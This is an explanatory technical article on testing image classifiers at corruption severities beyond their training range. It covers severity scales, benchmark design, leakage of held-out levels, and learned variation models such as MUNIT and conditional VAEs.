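# Robustness of Image Classifiers When Test Conditions Are More Severe Than Training Conditions

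## What it means for test conditions to exceed the training range

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples and tends to make more mistakes on images that look different from those examples. Sometimes the difference is only in degree. For example, a traffic-sign classifier may learn from photographs in which some signs have a dusting of snow, and then have to recognise a stop sign in a blizzard, with more snow than in any of its training photographs.

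Developers cannot easily solve this by adding blizzard photographs to the training set, because images of severe weather are scarce. Robey, Hassani and Pappas note in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that developers often have images with a little snow but struggle to collect images with a lot. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), researchers drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, recorded 1.4 million frames and labelled a sample by hand. The sample contained about 1,000 frames of dense fog and 5,500 of clear weather. General street-scene datasets contain far less fog. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reports roughly ten foggy images among the 25,000 in Mapillary Vistas, even though that dataset's makers deliberately included bad weather. Even a large fleet may record relatively little snow. Waymo's *Creating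 an all-weather Driver* (2025) mentions tens of thousands of miles in snow, while the company has driven over 100 million fully autonomous miles.

Images taken in severe conditions also take a long time to label. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, had professional annotators label 4,006 street images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness, at an average of 3.3 hours per image. The annotators labelled every pixel, and a classifier needs only one label per image, so labelling traffic signs would take less time. It would still involve the same difficulty, because parts of the images were unreadable even to people, and the annotators had to consult a clear-weather photograph of the same place. Researchers also cannot control the weather. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, observe that real fog comes mixed with changes in lighting and traffic, at a density that researchers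 can record but not choose. They instead used a driving simulator, which can show the same scene in clear air and at three set fog densities.

### Classifier, loss and distribution shift

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $w$ for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the classifier. A loss function $\ell(x, y; w)$ gives a number that is small when the classifier assigns high probability to the correct label and large when it does not. Standard training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training images as they are:

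$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(x_j, y_j; w)$$

Training a classifier to minimize its average loss on the training set is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The "risk" is the expected loss over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which the images come, and the training average estimates it. With enough examples the estimate is good, provided that the test images come from the same distribution.

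A distribution shift occurs when training and test data do not come from the same distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the images change but the relation between image and label stays the same, from shifts that change that relation. Snow on a stop sign is a covariate shift, since the sign is still a stop sign.

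Covariate shift is a broad category, however, and much of the work on it assumes that the test images lie inside the support of the training distribution, the region where it has nonzero probability. A developer can give blizzard images more weight if they make up one training image in a thousand, but not if the training set contains none. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states that outside the training support, the training distribution is compatible with any labelling. People know from their understanding of signs and snow that a snow-covered stop sign keeps its label, but a developer cannot confirm this from the training data.

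Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, supply the missing assumption by treating an image as the output of two hidden variables, $x = g(c, s)$. The label depends only on $c$ (here, which traffic sign it is), while $s$ (here, the snow) changes the picture but not the label. Extrapolation means recovering $c$ when $s$ is outside its training values. This gets harder as $s$ moves farther from those values, at least when the change affects every pixel.

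### Severity level and training range

A severity level is a step on an ordered scale of how strongly one kind of variation affects an image, with 0 meaning no variation. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (Chaar and Weidl, 2026) uses five levels, from clear to very heavy fog. Panwar and colleagues base their levels on a physical quantity, visibility, with values of about 165, 100 and 50 metres.

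Most scales have no such anchor, and their numbers rank the levels without measuring how far apart they are. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of a plant-disease classifier, shows how uneven the steps can be. Accuracy was 99.57% on clean images and 97.11% with additive noise at level 2, but fell to 67.33% at level 3 and 20.16% at level 5. Added brightness lowered accuracy by more than nine percentage points at level 1. Testing two levels above the training range can therefore reduce accuracy slightly or severely, depending on the type of variation and the level at which accuracy starts to drop sharply.

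Errors on the most severely corrupted images may not show that a classifier is weak, because people may be unable to read those images either. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, applies artificial corruptions to ordinary photographs at five severity levels, and *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the corruption often hides the object.

The training range is the set of severity levels used in any part of the training pipeline, with or without labels. A beyond-range test uses a kind of variation that was present in training, but at levels above that range. Unlabelled images count because some methods use them to learn what a variation such as snow looks like. Robey and colleagues ran their severity experiment on CURE-TSR, a set of street-sign images graded by severity. They trained the classifier on labelled images at level 0 only, but they trained a separate generator on unlabelled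 images at levels 0 and 2. The training range therefore reaches level 2, and levels 3 to 5 are beyond it.

By the same rule, a study that trains on the severe level falls outside this category, however hard its images are. Chaar and Weidl trained a separate object detector on each density of synthetic fog and raised recall (the share of objects found) in very heavy fog from 0.076 to 0.232. That gain depends on having very heavy fog to train on.

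### Three kinds of harder test

Papers on robustness call test conditions "harder" in at least three senses, and a classifier that handles conditions that are harder in one sense may not handle those that are harder in another.

The blizzard is a more severe form of a variation already present in training. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) isolates this case by setting the corruption levels of the training and test images separately. For each test level, accuracy was highest when the training level was about the same, and lower when the training images were cleaner or more heavily corrupted. The developer of the traffic-sign classifier cannot match the training images to a blizzard, and so needs a substitute for matching them.

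An unseen kind of variation is a type of change that was absent from training. *BIRD* (2025) trained "teacher" networks to withstand 15 types of corruption, including snow, fog and motion blur, and passed that robustness on to "student" networks. It then tested the students on four other types: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Whether a type counts as unseen depends partly on how the types are named. Defocus blur was in training and Gaussian blur was not, but the two look much alike, so a test of an "unseen kind" may be milder than it sounds. Such a test still measures whether robustness spreads from one type to another, but not how far it extends as a single type becomes more severe.

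In the remaining sense, test conditions exceed the training range when a network faces a stronger attack than it was trained on. A pixel-wise attack changes an image's pixel values to cause an error, with a limit on the total size of the change. In the most common version, no pixel value may change by more than a radius $\epsilon$. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses five such limits, from 2/255 to 32/255, where 255 is the full range from black to white. For example, a network trained at 8/255 might be attacked at 32/255.

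The radius measures the severity of an attack, but it is a poor scale for weather. One opaque snowflake over a dark part of a sign can change a pixel from black almost to white, so the radius must be close to 1 to allow it. But at a radius of one half, every image can already become the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly for all of them. So a radius large enough to allow the snowflake is too large for the classes to remain distinguishable. More severe forms of a familiar variation are therefore a separate problem, and they are the subject from here on.

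### Three families of remedy

Adversarial training began as a defence against deliberate attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated it as two nested problems. For each training image, an inner search looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, within a small set of permitted changes. An outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The permitted set is usually a norm ball, which contains every $\delta$ whose size $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ is at most $\epsilon$. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) still starts from the same maximization. The formulation is attractive because a small loss for every permitted change means that no permitted attack succeeds. This assurance does not cover changes outside the ball, and Mądry and colleagues left richer notions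 of similarity between images to future work.

In data augmentation, the developer chooses some transformations, such as rotations, crops or shifts in colour, and trains on copies of the images transformed at random rather than in the worst possible way. *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives the objective as each example's loss averaged over all its transformed versions, and notes that a common shortcut is to draw a few fresh transformations at each training step. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) assumes that the transformations form a mathematical group, so that each one has an inverse, and that a transformed image is about as probable as the original. Rotations fit these assumptions better than blizzards do, because no transformation can undo a blizzard and blizzard images are assumed to be rare. Practitioners use augmentation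 even when the assumptions don't hold. AugMix, for instance, blends several randomly chosen chains of hand-written transformations, with no claim that the result resembles weather.

Methods in the third family learn the transformation from data. A variation model is a function $G(x, \delta)$ that takes an image $x$ and a setting $\delta$ and returns the same scene under changed conditions. Robey and colleagues call $\delta$ the nuisance parameter and call $\Delta$, the set of settings allowed in training, the nuisance space. Ideally, one value of $\delta$ gives light snow and another gives a blizzard. Robey and colleagues learn $G$ from two unlabelled collections of images, such as clear and snowy photographs of different scenes. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn a similar generator from matched pairs, in which one image is an altered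 version of the other.

The reason to learn $G$ is that weather mostly lacks a usable formula. Fog is a partial exception. Panwar and colleagues compute it from the distance to each point in the scene and a single density coefficient, and doubling that coefficient halves the visibility. The coefficient can be raised beyond any value in the training set. A generator that has learned only from mild snow is not guaranteed to have a parameter like this, and its settings may cover many arrangements of light snow but no heavy snow.

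Waymo (2026) described a much larger generator, a world model for driving simulation that can re-render a street as foggy, rainy or snowy from a text instruction. It is built on a general video model pre-trained on a very broad range of video. If that video included blizzards, as seems likely, blizzards are within the training range of any classifier trained on the generator's output, even if the classifier's own photographs show only light snow.

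### The objectives side by side

Each objective in the table is an average over the $n$ training images, as in standard training. $T$ is the developer's collection of hand-written transformations, and $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}$ is the average over transformations $t$ drawn from $T$.

| Method | Training objective | Source of the altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | $\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon} \ell(x_j+\delta,\, y_j;\, w)$ | All small pixel-wise changes |
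| Data augmentation | $\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \ell(t(x_j),\, y_j;\, w)$ | Transformations written by hand |
| Learned variation model | $\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell(G(x_j,\delta),\, y_j;\, w)$ | A generator learned from data |

Robey and colleagues show that adversarial training is a special case of the objective for variation models, in which $G(x, \delta) = x + \delta$ and $\Delta$ is the norm ball $\{\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon\}$. If the ball contains only $\delta = 0$, the objective becomes standard training. However, $\delta$ represents something very different in additive and learned models. In the additive model, it has one entry for every pixel value in the image. In the learned models that Robey and colleagues display, it has eight entries, and a small change in one of them can alter the whole image.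 Wong and Kolter describe the change from additive to learned models geometrically, as moving the ball from the space of pixels to the space of the generator's settings.

Data augmentation also fits the pattern if an average over random settings replaces the maximum and $\delta$ selects a hand-written transformation. The distinction between data augmentation and a variation model is small. Rotation, for example, is a variation model with a known formula and one setting, the angle. Robey and colleagues also train with random draws from a learned $G$, which amounts to data augmentation with a learned transformation.

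The methods therefore differ both in where the altered images come from and in whether training uses typical ones or the worst ones. A comparison that changes both at once cannot separate their effects. Learning $G$ also requires photographs of real snow, which hand-written transformations do not need, so a fair baseline should use those photographs too. The simplest such baseline is standard training with the labelled mild snow images added to the training set.

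The evidence then has to show whether training on mild variation improves accuracy at severe variation beyond what the mild images alone would give. If training does help, the evidence also has to show whether the source of the variation (a norm ball, a programmer or a learned generator) matters.

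## Setting up a test with the stronger severities held out

The order of decisions matters in a beyond-range test. Someone who adjusts a classifier until it copes with heavy snow, and then reports its accuracy in heavy snow, has not tested it on anything new. The steps are:

1. Choose one kind of variation, such as snow, and keep the rest of the image as constant as possible.
2. Fix an ordered severity scale before testing any classifier on it.
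3. Set the highest level that any part of the training pipeline may use.
4. Reserve every level above it for the final test, and use scenes there that do not appear in training.
5. Choose the hyperparameters (settings that the developer picks, such as the length of training) using only images within the training range.

*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) found that several conditions change at once in earlier traffic-sign datasets, which is also the problem with photographs of real fog. The graded test sets described below therefore all produce the variation artificially.

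With artificial variation, the same scene exists at every level, so there is a risk that a stop sign in the level 5 test set is also in the training set at level 0. The signs in CURE-TSR, the street-sign dataset that Robey and colleagues used, come from 49 videos. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) assigned whole videos to training or testing, in a ratio of about 70 to 30, which keeps neighbouring frames of one sign in the same set.

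Choosing hyperparameters without the reserved levels is difficult because the settings that work best in light snow may not work best in a blizzard. One option is to hold out the highest training level while choosing them. If the training limit is level 2, the developer can train on levels 0 and 1, pick the settings with the best accuracy at level 2, and then train the final classifier on all three levels. This assumes that settings that help one level above the training range also help three levels above it.

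Two recent studies of larger systems also hold out stronger settings. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for models that drive from camera images, includes a model trained with a blur radius of 4 pixels and brightness cut to half, and tests it with a radius of 6 pixels and brightness cut to a quarter. It lists these tests as "severe seen", where "seen" means that the training images included the same kinds of corruption, though not at these strengths. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), a study of language models that accept images, keeps the heavy settings of its final test out of training.

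### Severity scales in use

CURE-TSR contains 2,206,106 images of 14 types of traffic sign. Temel, Kwon and colleagues cropped the images from Belgian street video and from scenes rendered in a game engine. There are 12 conditions, including snow, rain, haze, blur and a dirty lens, each at five severity levels above the clean level 0. The researchers added the graded weather to the finished video with Adobe After Effects, a visual-effects program. In the Belgian footage, according to the 2019 paper by Temel and colleagues, snow is a white glow plus simulated snowfall of 10,000 to 140,000 drops, and haze includes a pale grey layer whose opacity rises from 10% to 50%.

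These levels were set by eye. Level 1 leaves the signs as visible as before, level 2 begins to affect small and distant signs, and level 5 makes those signs nearly impossible to see. A large, close sign may still be easy to read at level 5, so difficulty varies widely within that level.

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, generate each type with an algorithm and set its strength at each level by hand. Where possible, they also vary the details within a level, for example by giving every image a different fog cloud. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*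 (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that robustness on images of this size did not predict robustness on larger ones, so CIFAR-10-C results may not carry over to larger images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to test unseen kinds of variation. They discourage training on its corruptions at any level, and ask researchers who do to state it clearly. A beyond-range test has to depart from this advice because it uses the milder levels for training. Robey and colleagues also depart from it in their ImageNet-C experiment, where they train a generator on a corruption using ten object categories and test the classifier on the same corruption using fifty others. This is not a beyond-range test because it holds out categories rather than severity levels.

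CNS-Bench, by Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, replaces hand-written effects with a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image over many small steps. It covers 14 changes. Six are weather or airborne particles (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm) and eight are styles, such as cartoon or tattoo. A text instruction such as "in heavy snow" can only switch a change on or off, and it often alters the composition of the picture as well. To get intermediate degrees, Dünkel and colleagues train a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, that captures the difference between an object and the same object in heavy snow. They then add it to the generator's weights $\theta$ in a chosen amount $s$:

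$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}$$

Raising $s$ adds more snow, and the published images use values from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. Each combination of object and change has its own adapter, so 100 object categories and 14 changes require 1,400 adapters, each of which takes one to two hours to train. The adapter is switched off for the first quarter of the generation steps, when the picture's layout forms, so the object stays roughly in place as the snow increases.

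At a high $s$, the object may vanish or turn into something else, and misclassifying such an image doesn't show that the classifier lacks robustness. To remove these images, Dünkel and colleagues discard any image that fails any two of four automatic checks. Two checks compare the image with a text description, and two compare it with its snow-free version. On images they had labelled by hand, this filter caught 88% of the spoiled images and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. A filter based on text alone caught 90% but discarded 36% of the good ones. Many of those were merely difficult, so the text filter made classifiers look more robust than they were. In a user study, about 1% of the images that passed the full filter did not show the intended object.

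They also compared the generated weather with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs that includes unusual weather. A classifier trained on OOD-CV's ordinary photographs stayed at about 95% accuracy on generated weather up to $s = 1.5$, then fell from $s = 2$ onward, most steeply in fog. It still did better on the generated images than on the real ones. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the difference to other problems in the real photographs, such as low image quality. The generated weather may also be too easy to classify.

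Their tests of more than 40 classifiers show why testing at a single severity level is not enough. As the painting style grew stronger, a standard vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) went from outperforming the models it was compared with to trailing them. The failure points, meaning the lowest severity at which each image is misclassified, show that errors in snow accumulated gradually, while the cartoon style caused many classifiers to fail at around $s = 1.5$. Networks pre-trained on unlabelled ImageNet images were more robust, on average, than one pre-trained on a larger labelled collection.

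CNS-Bench is less suitable as a source of mild training images. Each snow adapter learns from the phrase "heavy snow", so even light snow at $s = 0.5$ comes from a generator that has already learned the severe case.

### Recording which component saw which level

A pipeline with a generator has at least two components that learn from images, and they may see different levels. The simplest safeguard is a table with a row for each component. For the CURE-TSR experiment by Robey and colleagues, it looks like this:

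| Component | Level 0 | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator $G$ | Images without labels | Images without labels | Nothing |
| Classifier trained with $G$ | Images with labels | Only imitations produced by $G$ | Final test |
| Baseline: standard training | Images with labels | Images with labels | Final test |
| Baseline: adversarial training | Images with labels | Images with labels | Final test |

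The classifier never receives a real level 2 image, so without the generator's row, good accuracy at level 2 would look like extrapolation.

No method in the table trains on severities above level 2, so none has an advantage in severity. The baselines do have labels that the classifier trained with $G$ lacks, which Robey and colleagues describe as somewhat unfair to their own method. The labels therefore cannot explain any lead that this classifier has over the baselines. If it had done worse, the comparison could not have separated the effect of the generator from that of the missing labels.

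However, the labels may be less useful than they seem. Level 2 images in CURE-TSR are altered copies of level 0 footage, so the labelled images show no new signs. When Temel and colleagues added 3,080 altered copies of their own training images, covering 11 conditions, average accuracy fell by 0.45%. That experiment used small, simple classifiers and mixed many conditions, so it is weak evidence about the effect of adding labelled snow images alone.

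A full record needs two more rows, one for the images used to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training, and one for any training the networks had before the experiment.

### Problems with the scale

Steps between severity levels can be uneven because the settings themselves are unevenly spaced. For the noise condition in the Belgian video, Temel and colleagues set the effect at 20, 40, 60, 70 and 71, so the last step barely changes the setting. A higher level may also leave a particular sign unchanged, since the dirty-lens effect adds dirt across the whole frame and the new dirt may not fall on the sign. On CNS-Bench, ResNet-50, a standard network, lost one percentage point of accuracy between $s = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, averaged over all 14 changes, but eight points between $s = 2$ and $s = 2.5$.

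Severity levels are even less comparable between benchmarks. A blur radius of 4 pixels is the strongest level in *Beyond Feature Fidelity* but the training level in *GWMDriveVLA*, and its effect depends on image size. A study should therefore report the underlying settings and the accuracy at each level, because "three levels above the training range" has no fixed meaning.

Researchers can reduce the unevenness by measuring the images before they test any classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) compared clean and corrupted versions of 500 images per dataset, measuring pixel-by-pixel difference and structural similarity. It required both measures to worsen at every level and stay within a set band, but some corruptions were still harsher than others at level 5. These measures can also miss what matters to a classifier. Brightening a whole photograph changes every pixel but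 may leave a road sign easy to read, while a small patch of snow can hide the digit that distinguishes two speed limits. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a continuous scale tied to human perception, from the original image to the loss of all visible information. Over this wider range, it found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had shown.

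Researchers can also check whether images at the top of a severity scale are still readable. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LAION-C*, a benchmark of six artificial distortions and 16 object categories. They showed distorted images to 19 people for 2.5 seconds each, and they trained a classifier on the exact distortions to find out how much usable information was left. At the top level of a distortion that redraws the photograph in short vertical lines, training raised accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%, so most of the information had survived. At the top level of a mosaic made from other photographs, accuracy after training reached only 47.7%.

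The two checks can disagree. Averaged over the whole benchmark, the best classifier scored 67.5% and the best person 55.2%, and Li and colleagues suspect that classifiers used small background details that people overlooked. A level that people cannot read may therefore still be a fair test for a classifier. For snow, a researcher could train a separate reference classifier on levels 3 to 5 and use its accuracy as a rough guide to what is achievable. The researcher must not use the reference classifier to design or tune the methods under test.

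How well synthetic weather represents real weather is also uncertain. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares how models trained on street scenes perform on artificial corruptions and on ACDC, the set of real images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Models that did well on the artificial corruptions tended strongly to do well on ACDC, at least when the study averaged over all the corruptions. This supports using synthetic images to rank models, but it does not show that accuracy falls by the same amount on both. The comparison also used only severity level 3, so it cannot show whether raising the severity of an artificial corruption resembles worsening weather.

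One software effect produces all the snow in CURE-TSR, so snow at level 5 has much the same texture as snow at level 2, only more of it. A real blizzard also darkens the scene and leaves snow stuck to the sign. This difference matters particularly for a learned generator, which may extrapolate the software effect well but fail to reproduce severe weather.

### Leakage from the reserved levels

Leakage occurs when information about the reserved levels reaches the training pipeline, most directly through training on them. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) show how much this can change a result. They built graded corruptions for 12 medical image datasets and used the same corruptions, drawn from levels 1 to 5, as data augmentation. This raised the average score on the corrupted test images by 9.2 points on a 100-point scale. When they trained and tested on different categories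 of corruption, the gain was 4.0 points, about the same as the 3.9 from a generic augmentation method. They held out categories of corruption rather than severity levels, but scores could be inflated in the same way if a study that tested on severe snow also trained on it.

Reserved images can also influence the classifier through tuning, which is harder to notice because the classifier never trains on them. The developer tries several settings, checks each at levels 3 to 5 and keeps the best. One of Robey and colleagues' training methods searches for a difficult generator setting in $k$ steps, and its test accuracy on photographs of house numbers ranged from 75.6% to 81.9% depending on $k$. That was a different task, with no reserved severity levels, but if a developer chose $k$ by accuracy at the reserved levels, several points of an apparent gain in robustness could come from that choice.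 Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruption types for tuning so that researchers don't have to tune on the main 15.

Severe cases are hardest to keep out of the pre-training data. Many classifiers start from weights that another organisation trained on images from the web, and those images may already include the severe cases. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur and weather. Large models trained on such data do well on ImageNet-C, but Li and colleagues note that this could reflect either real robustness or familiarity with the corruptions. They designed their own distortions to be artificial enough that they would rarely occur online, and a statistical comparison confirmed that the distorted images were further from the LAION images than the ImageNet-C images were.

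This solution works for unseen kinds of variation but not for stronger snow, because photographs of blizzards are common on the web. To test performance truly beyond the training range, a researcher can train every network from random weights on images whose severity levels are known. If the networks are pre-trained instead, the record's pre-training row should list every severity level unless a search of the data gives good reason to leave some out. Two methods that start from the same pre-trained weights can still be compared fairly, but their accuracy in heavy snow no longer measures extrapolation from light snow.

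## Learning a model of variation from mild examples

A developer who has photographs of traffic signs in clear weather and in light snow can use them to train a variation model, which then generates snowy images for the classifier. How the model learns depends on whether the photographs come in matched pairs. Either way, it trains only on light snow, so it may be unable to generate heavier snow.

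### Learning from unpaired images

Robey and colleagues start with two unlabelled sets of images, which need not show the same scenes. Set $A$ contains images without the variation, such as signs in clear weather, and set $B$ contains images with it, such as signs in snow. Write $\mathbb{P}_A$ and $\mathbb{P}_B$ for the distributions that the two sets come from, and $\mathbb{P}_\Delta$ for a simple distribution over the nuisance parameter $\delta$, such as a normal distribution. The aim is a generator $G$ for which

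$$\mathbb{P}_B = G_\#(\mathbb{P}_A \times \mathbb{P}_\Delta)$$

The symbol $\#$ denotes a push-forward, the distribution that results from passing random inputs through a function. If someone repeatedly draws a clear image and a random setting and applies $G$ to them, the results should have the same distribution as the snowy photographs. The random setting is needed because one clear scene corresponds to many snowy ones, with the flakes in different places. No real generator meets the aim exactly, so training looks for the generator weights $\theta$ that bring the two distributions as close as possible:

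$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \; d\big(\mathbb{P}_B,\; (G_\theta)_\#(\mathbb{P}_A \times \mathbb{P}_\Delta)\big)$$

Here $d$ is a measure of the distance between distributions.

This aim does not require the sign to stay the same. A generator could ignore the clear photograph, use $\delta$ to produce a random snowy sign, and still satisfy the equation. Robey and colleagues get the missing constraint from the network they use, MUNIT (Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation), which other researchers developed to convert images from one style to another.

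MUNIT has an encoder and a decoder for each set. An encoder splits an image into two codes, which are arrays of numbers. The content code should hold what the two sets have in common, such as the sign, and the style code should hold what is particular to one set, such as its weather. MUNIT adds snow to a clear photograph in three steps:

1. The encoder for set $A$ splits the photograph into a content code and a style code.
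2. A new style code, drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, replaces the old one.
3. The decoder for set $B$ combines the content code with the new style code to make a snowy image.

The new style code is $\delta$, and the three steps together make up $G$. MUNIT also learns to turn snowy images into clear ones, but Robey and colleagues do not use that mapping.

Training combines four losses:

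- **Image reconstruction.** Encoding an image and decoding it again within its own set should return the same image.
- **Content reconstruction.** When the decoder for set $B$ has made a snowy image, the encoder for set $B$ should recover the content code that went into it.
- **Style reconstruction.** The encoder should also recover the style code.
- **Adversarial loss.** For each set, a network called a discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, while the decoder learns to produce images that the discriminator takes for real. A generator and discriminator that train against each other in this way form a generative adversarial network (GAN).

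The total loss weights image reconstruction by 10 and each of the other losses by 1. The content loss discourages the generator from replacing the sign. The style loss stops it from ignoring $\delta$, because the encoder could not recover a style code that had no effect on the image. However, different settings of $\delta$ only have to produce different images, which need not differ in the amount of snow.

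None of the losses uses the label, so the method has to assume that the generator preserves it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis with another version of the method, makes this assumption explicit and considers only generators that preserve an image's label at every setting. If a generator changed a speed limit sign from 30 to 80 while adding snow, the classifier would train on an image with the wrong label.

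### Choosing the nuisance space

Once the generator is ready, the developer has to choose the nuisance space $\Delta$, the set of settings that classifier training may use. One decision is how many entries $\delta$ should have. According to Robey and colleagues, there should be few enough for an efficient search but enough to describe the variation. Two entries were enough for small, simple images such as handwritten digits and house numbers. Eight worked better for German traffic signs at 64 by 64 pixels, and also captured the main variation in ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224. A pixel-wise attack on a photograph of that size searches over 150,528 numbers.

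The other decision is how far each entry may range. Robey and colleagues set fixed limits, which they give as 0 and 1 for a gallery of example images but as −1 and 1 for every experiment in their discussion of settings. Robey's thesis uses two entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, with no fixed limits.

The choice matters because MUNIT trains on style codes from a standard normal distribution, and about 68% of that distribution's values lie between −1 and 1. Both entries of a two-entry code fall in this range 47% of the time, but all entries of an eight-entry code do so only about 5% of the time. All eight fall between 0 and 1 only about 0.02% of the time. A classifier that trains only on settings inside the box may therefore cover a small part of the variation that the generator has learned. If the heaviest snow in set $B$ corresponds to style codes outside the box, the classifier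 never trains on it, even though it is within the training range.

Robey and colleagues do not consider the size of the box fundamental and leave varying it to future work. A somewhat larger box would mainly add settings that occurred during the generator's training. A much larger one would include settings that almost never occurred there, and these might produce heavier snow or meaningless images.

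### Learning from matched pairs

Wong and Kolter train on pairs $(x, \tilde{x})$, in which $\tilde{x}$ is an altered version of $x$. Their generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

- The encoder receives both images and describes the change from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ as a normal distribution over a latent vector $z$, a list of numbers that works like $\delta$.
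- The prior network receives only $x$ and predicts which values of $z$ are likely.
- The decoder receives $x$ and $z$ and tries to reproduce $\tilde{x}$. It serves as the variation model, $G(x, z)$.

Write $q(z \mid x, \tilde{x})$ for the encoder's distribution and $p(z \mid x)$ for the prior network's. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x, \tilde{x})}\big[\log p(\tilde{x} \mid z, x)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, \tilde{x}) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)$$

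The first term is large when the decoder reproduces the altered image accurately. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This term keeps the encoder's values of $z$ close to those that the prior network can predict from $x$ alone. After training, a developer can make new altered images without the encoder by choosing a likely $z$ and running the decoder.

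The permitted values of $z$ form a ball. If $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and spread that the prior network predicts, the learned set of altered images is

$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, G(x, z) : z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,u, \;\; \lVert u \rVert_2 \le \epsilon \,\}$$

To choose the radius $\epsilon$, Wong and Kolter encode held-out pairs and take the largest distance of any mean code from the centre. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this gave a radius of 28, although half of the codes lay within 3.9 of the centre. They deliberately chose a large radius because they consider a set that is too large safer than one that is too small when the set represents possible attacks.

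### What the theorems guarantee

Wong and Kolter define two properties that a learned set should have. The necessary subset property holds for a real pair if the set contains an image within a stated error of $\tilde{x}$. This matters when training searches the set for the worst case, because the search then covers the real change. The sufficient likelihood property holds if random draws from the set give $\tilde{x}$ at least a stated average likelihood. This matters when training uses random draws, because realistic changes should then come up often.

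Two theorems connect these properties to the training objective. Suppose that, when the encoder has seen both images of a pair, the decoder reproduces $\tilde{x}$ with an average squared error of at most $e$. Suppose also that each dimension $i$ of $z$ contributes no more than a limit set by $K_i$ to the KL divergence. Let $r$ be the radius that contains a share $1-\alpha$ of the probability of a standard normal distribution. The first theorem states that some $z$ exists with

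$$\left\lVert \frac{z - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \right\rVert_2 \le Br + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert G(x, z) - \tilde{x} \rVert_2^2 \le \frac{e}{1-\alpha}$$

where $B$ is a constant that depends on the $K_i$. The central step is an argument about averages. If every code within radius $r$ of the encoder's mean had an error above $e/(1-\alpha)$, those codes alone would push the average above $e$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, at least one code in the ball has no more than twice the average error. The ball in the definition of $\mathcal{S}(x)$ has a different centre, the prior network's mean, and the terms $B$ and $\sqrt{\sum_i K_i}$ allow for the difference.

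The second theorem bounds the average squared error by $eH/(1-\alpha)$ when $z$ is drawn at random from the prior network's distribution, cut off at radius $r$. The factor $H$ grows exponentially with the $K_i$ and with $r$, so this bound can be far looser than the first. Wong and Kolter consider some gap desirable because a set that contains many different changes should not produce only images close to one particular $\tilde{x}$.

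Both theorems depend on how well the networks handle the given pair of images. If training included only light snow, the theorems give no guarantee for a clear photograph and its blizzard version, because the encoder may represent the blizzard poorly and the decoder may be unable to generate it. The error $e$ is then large and the bound is useless.

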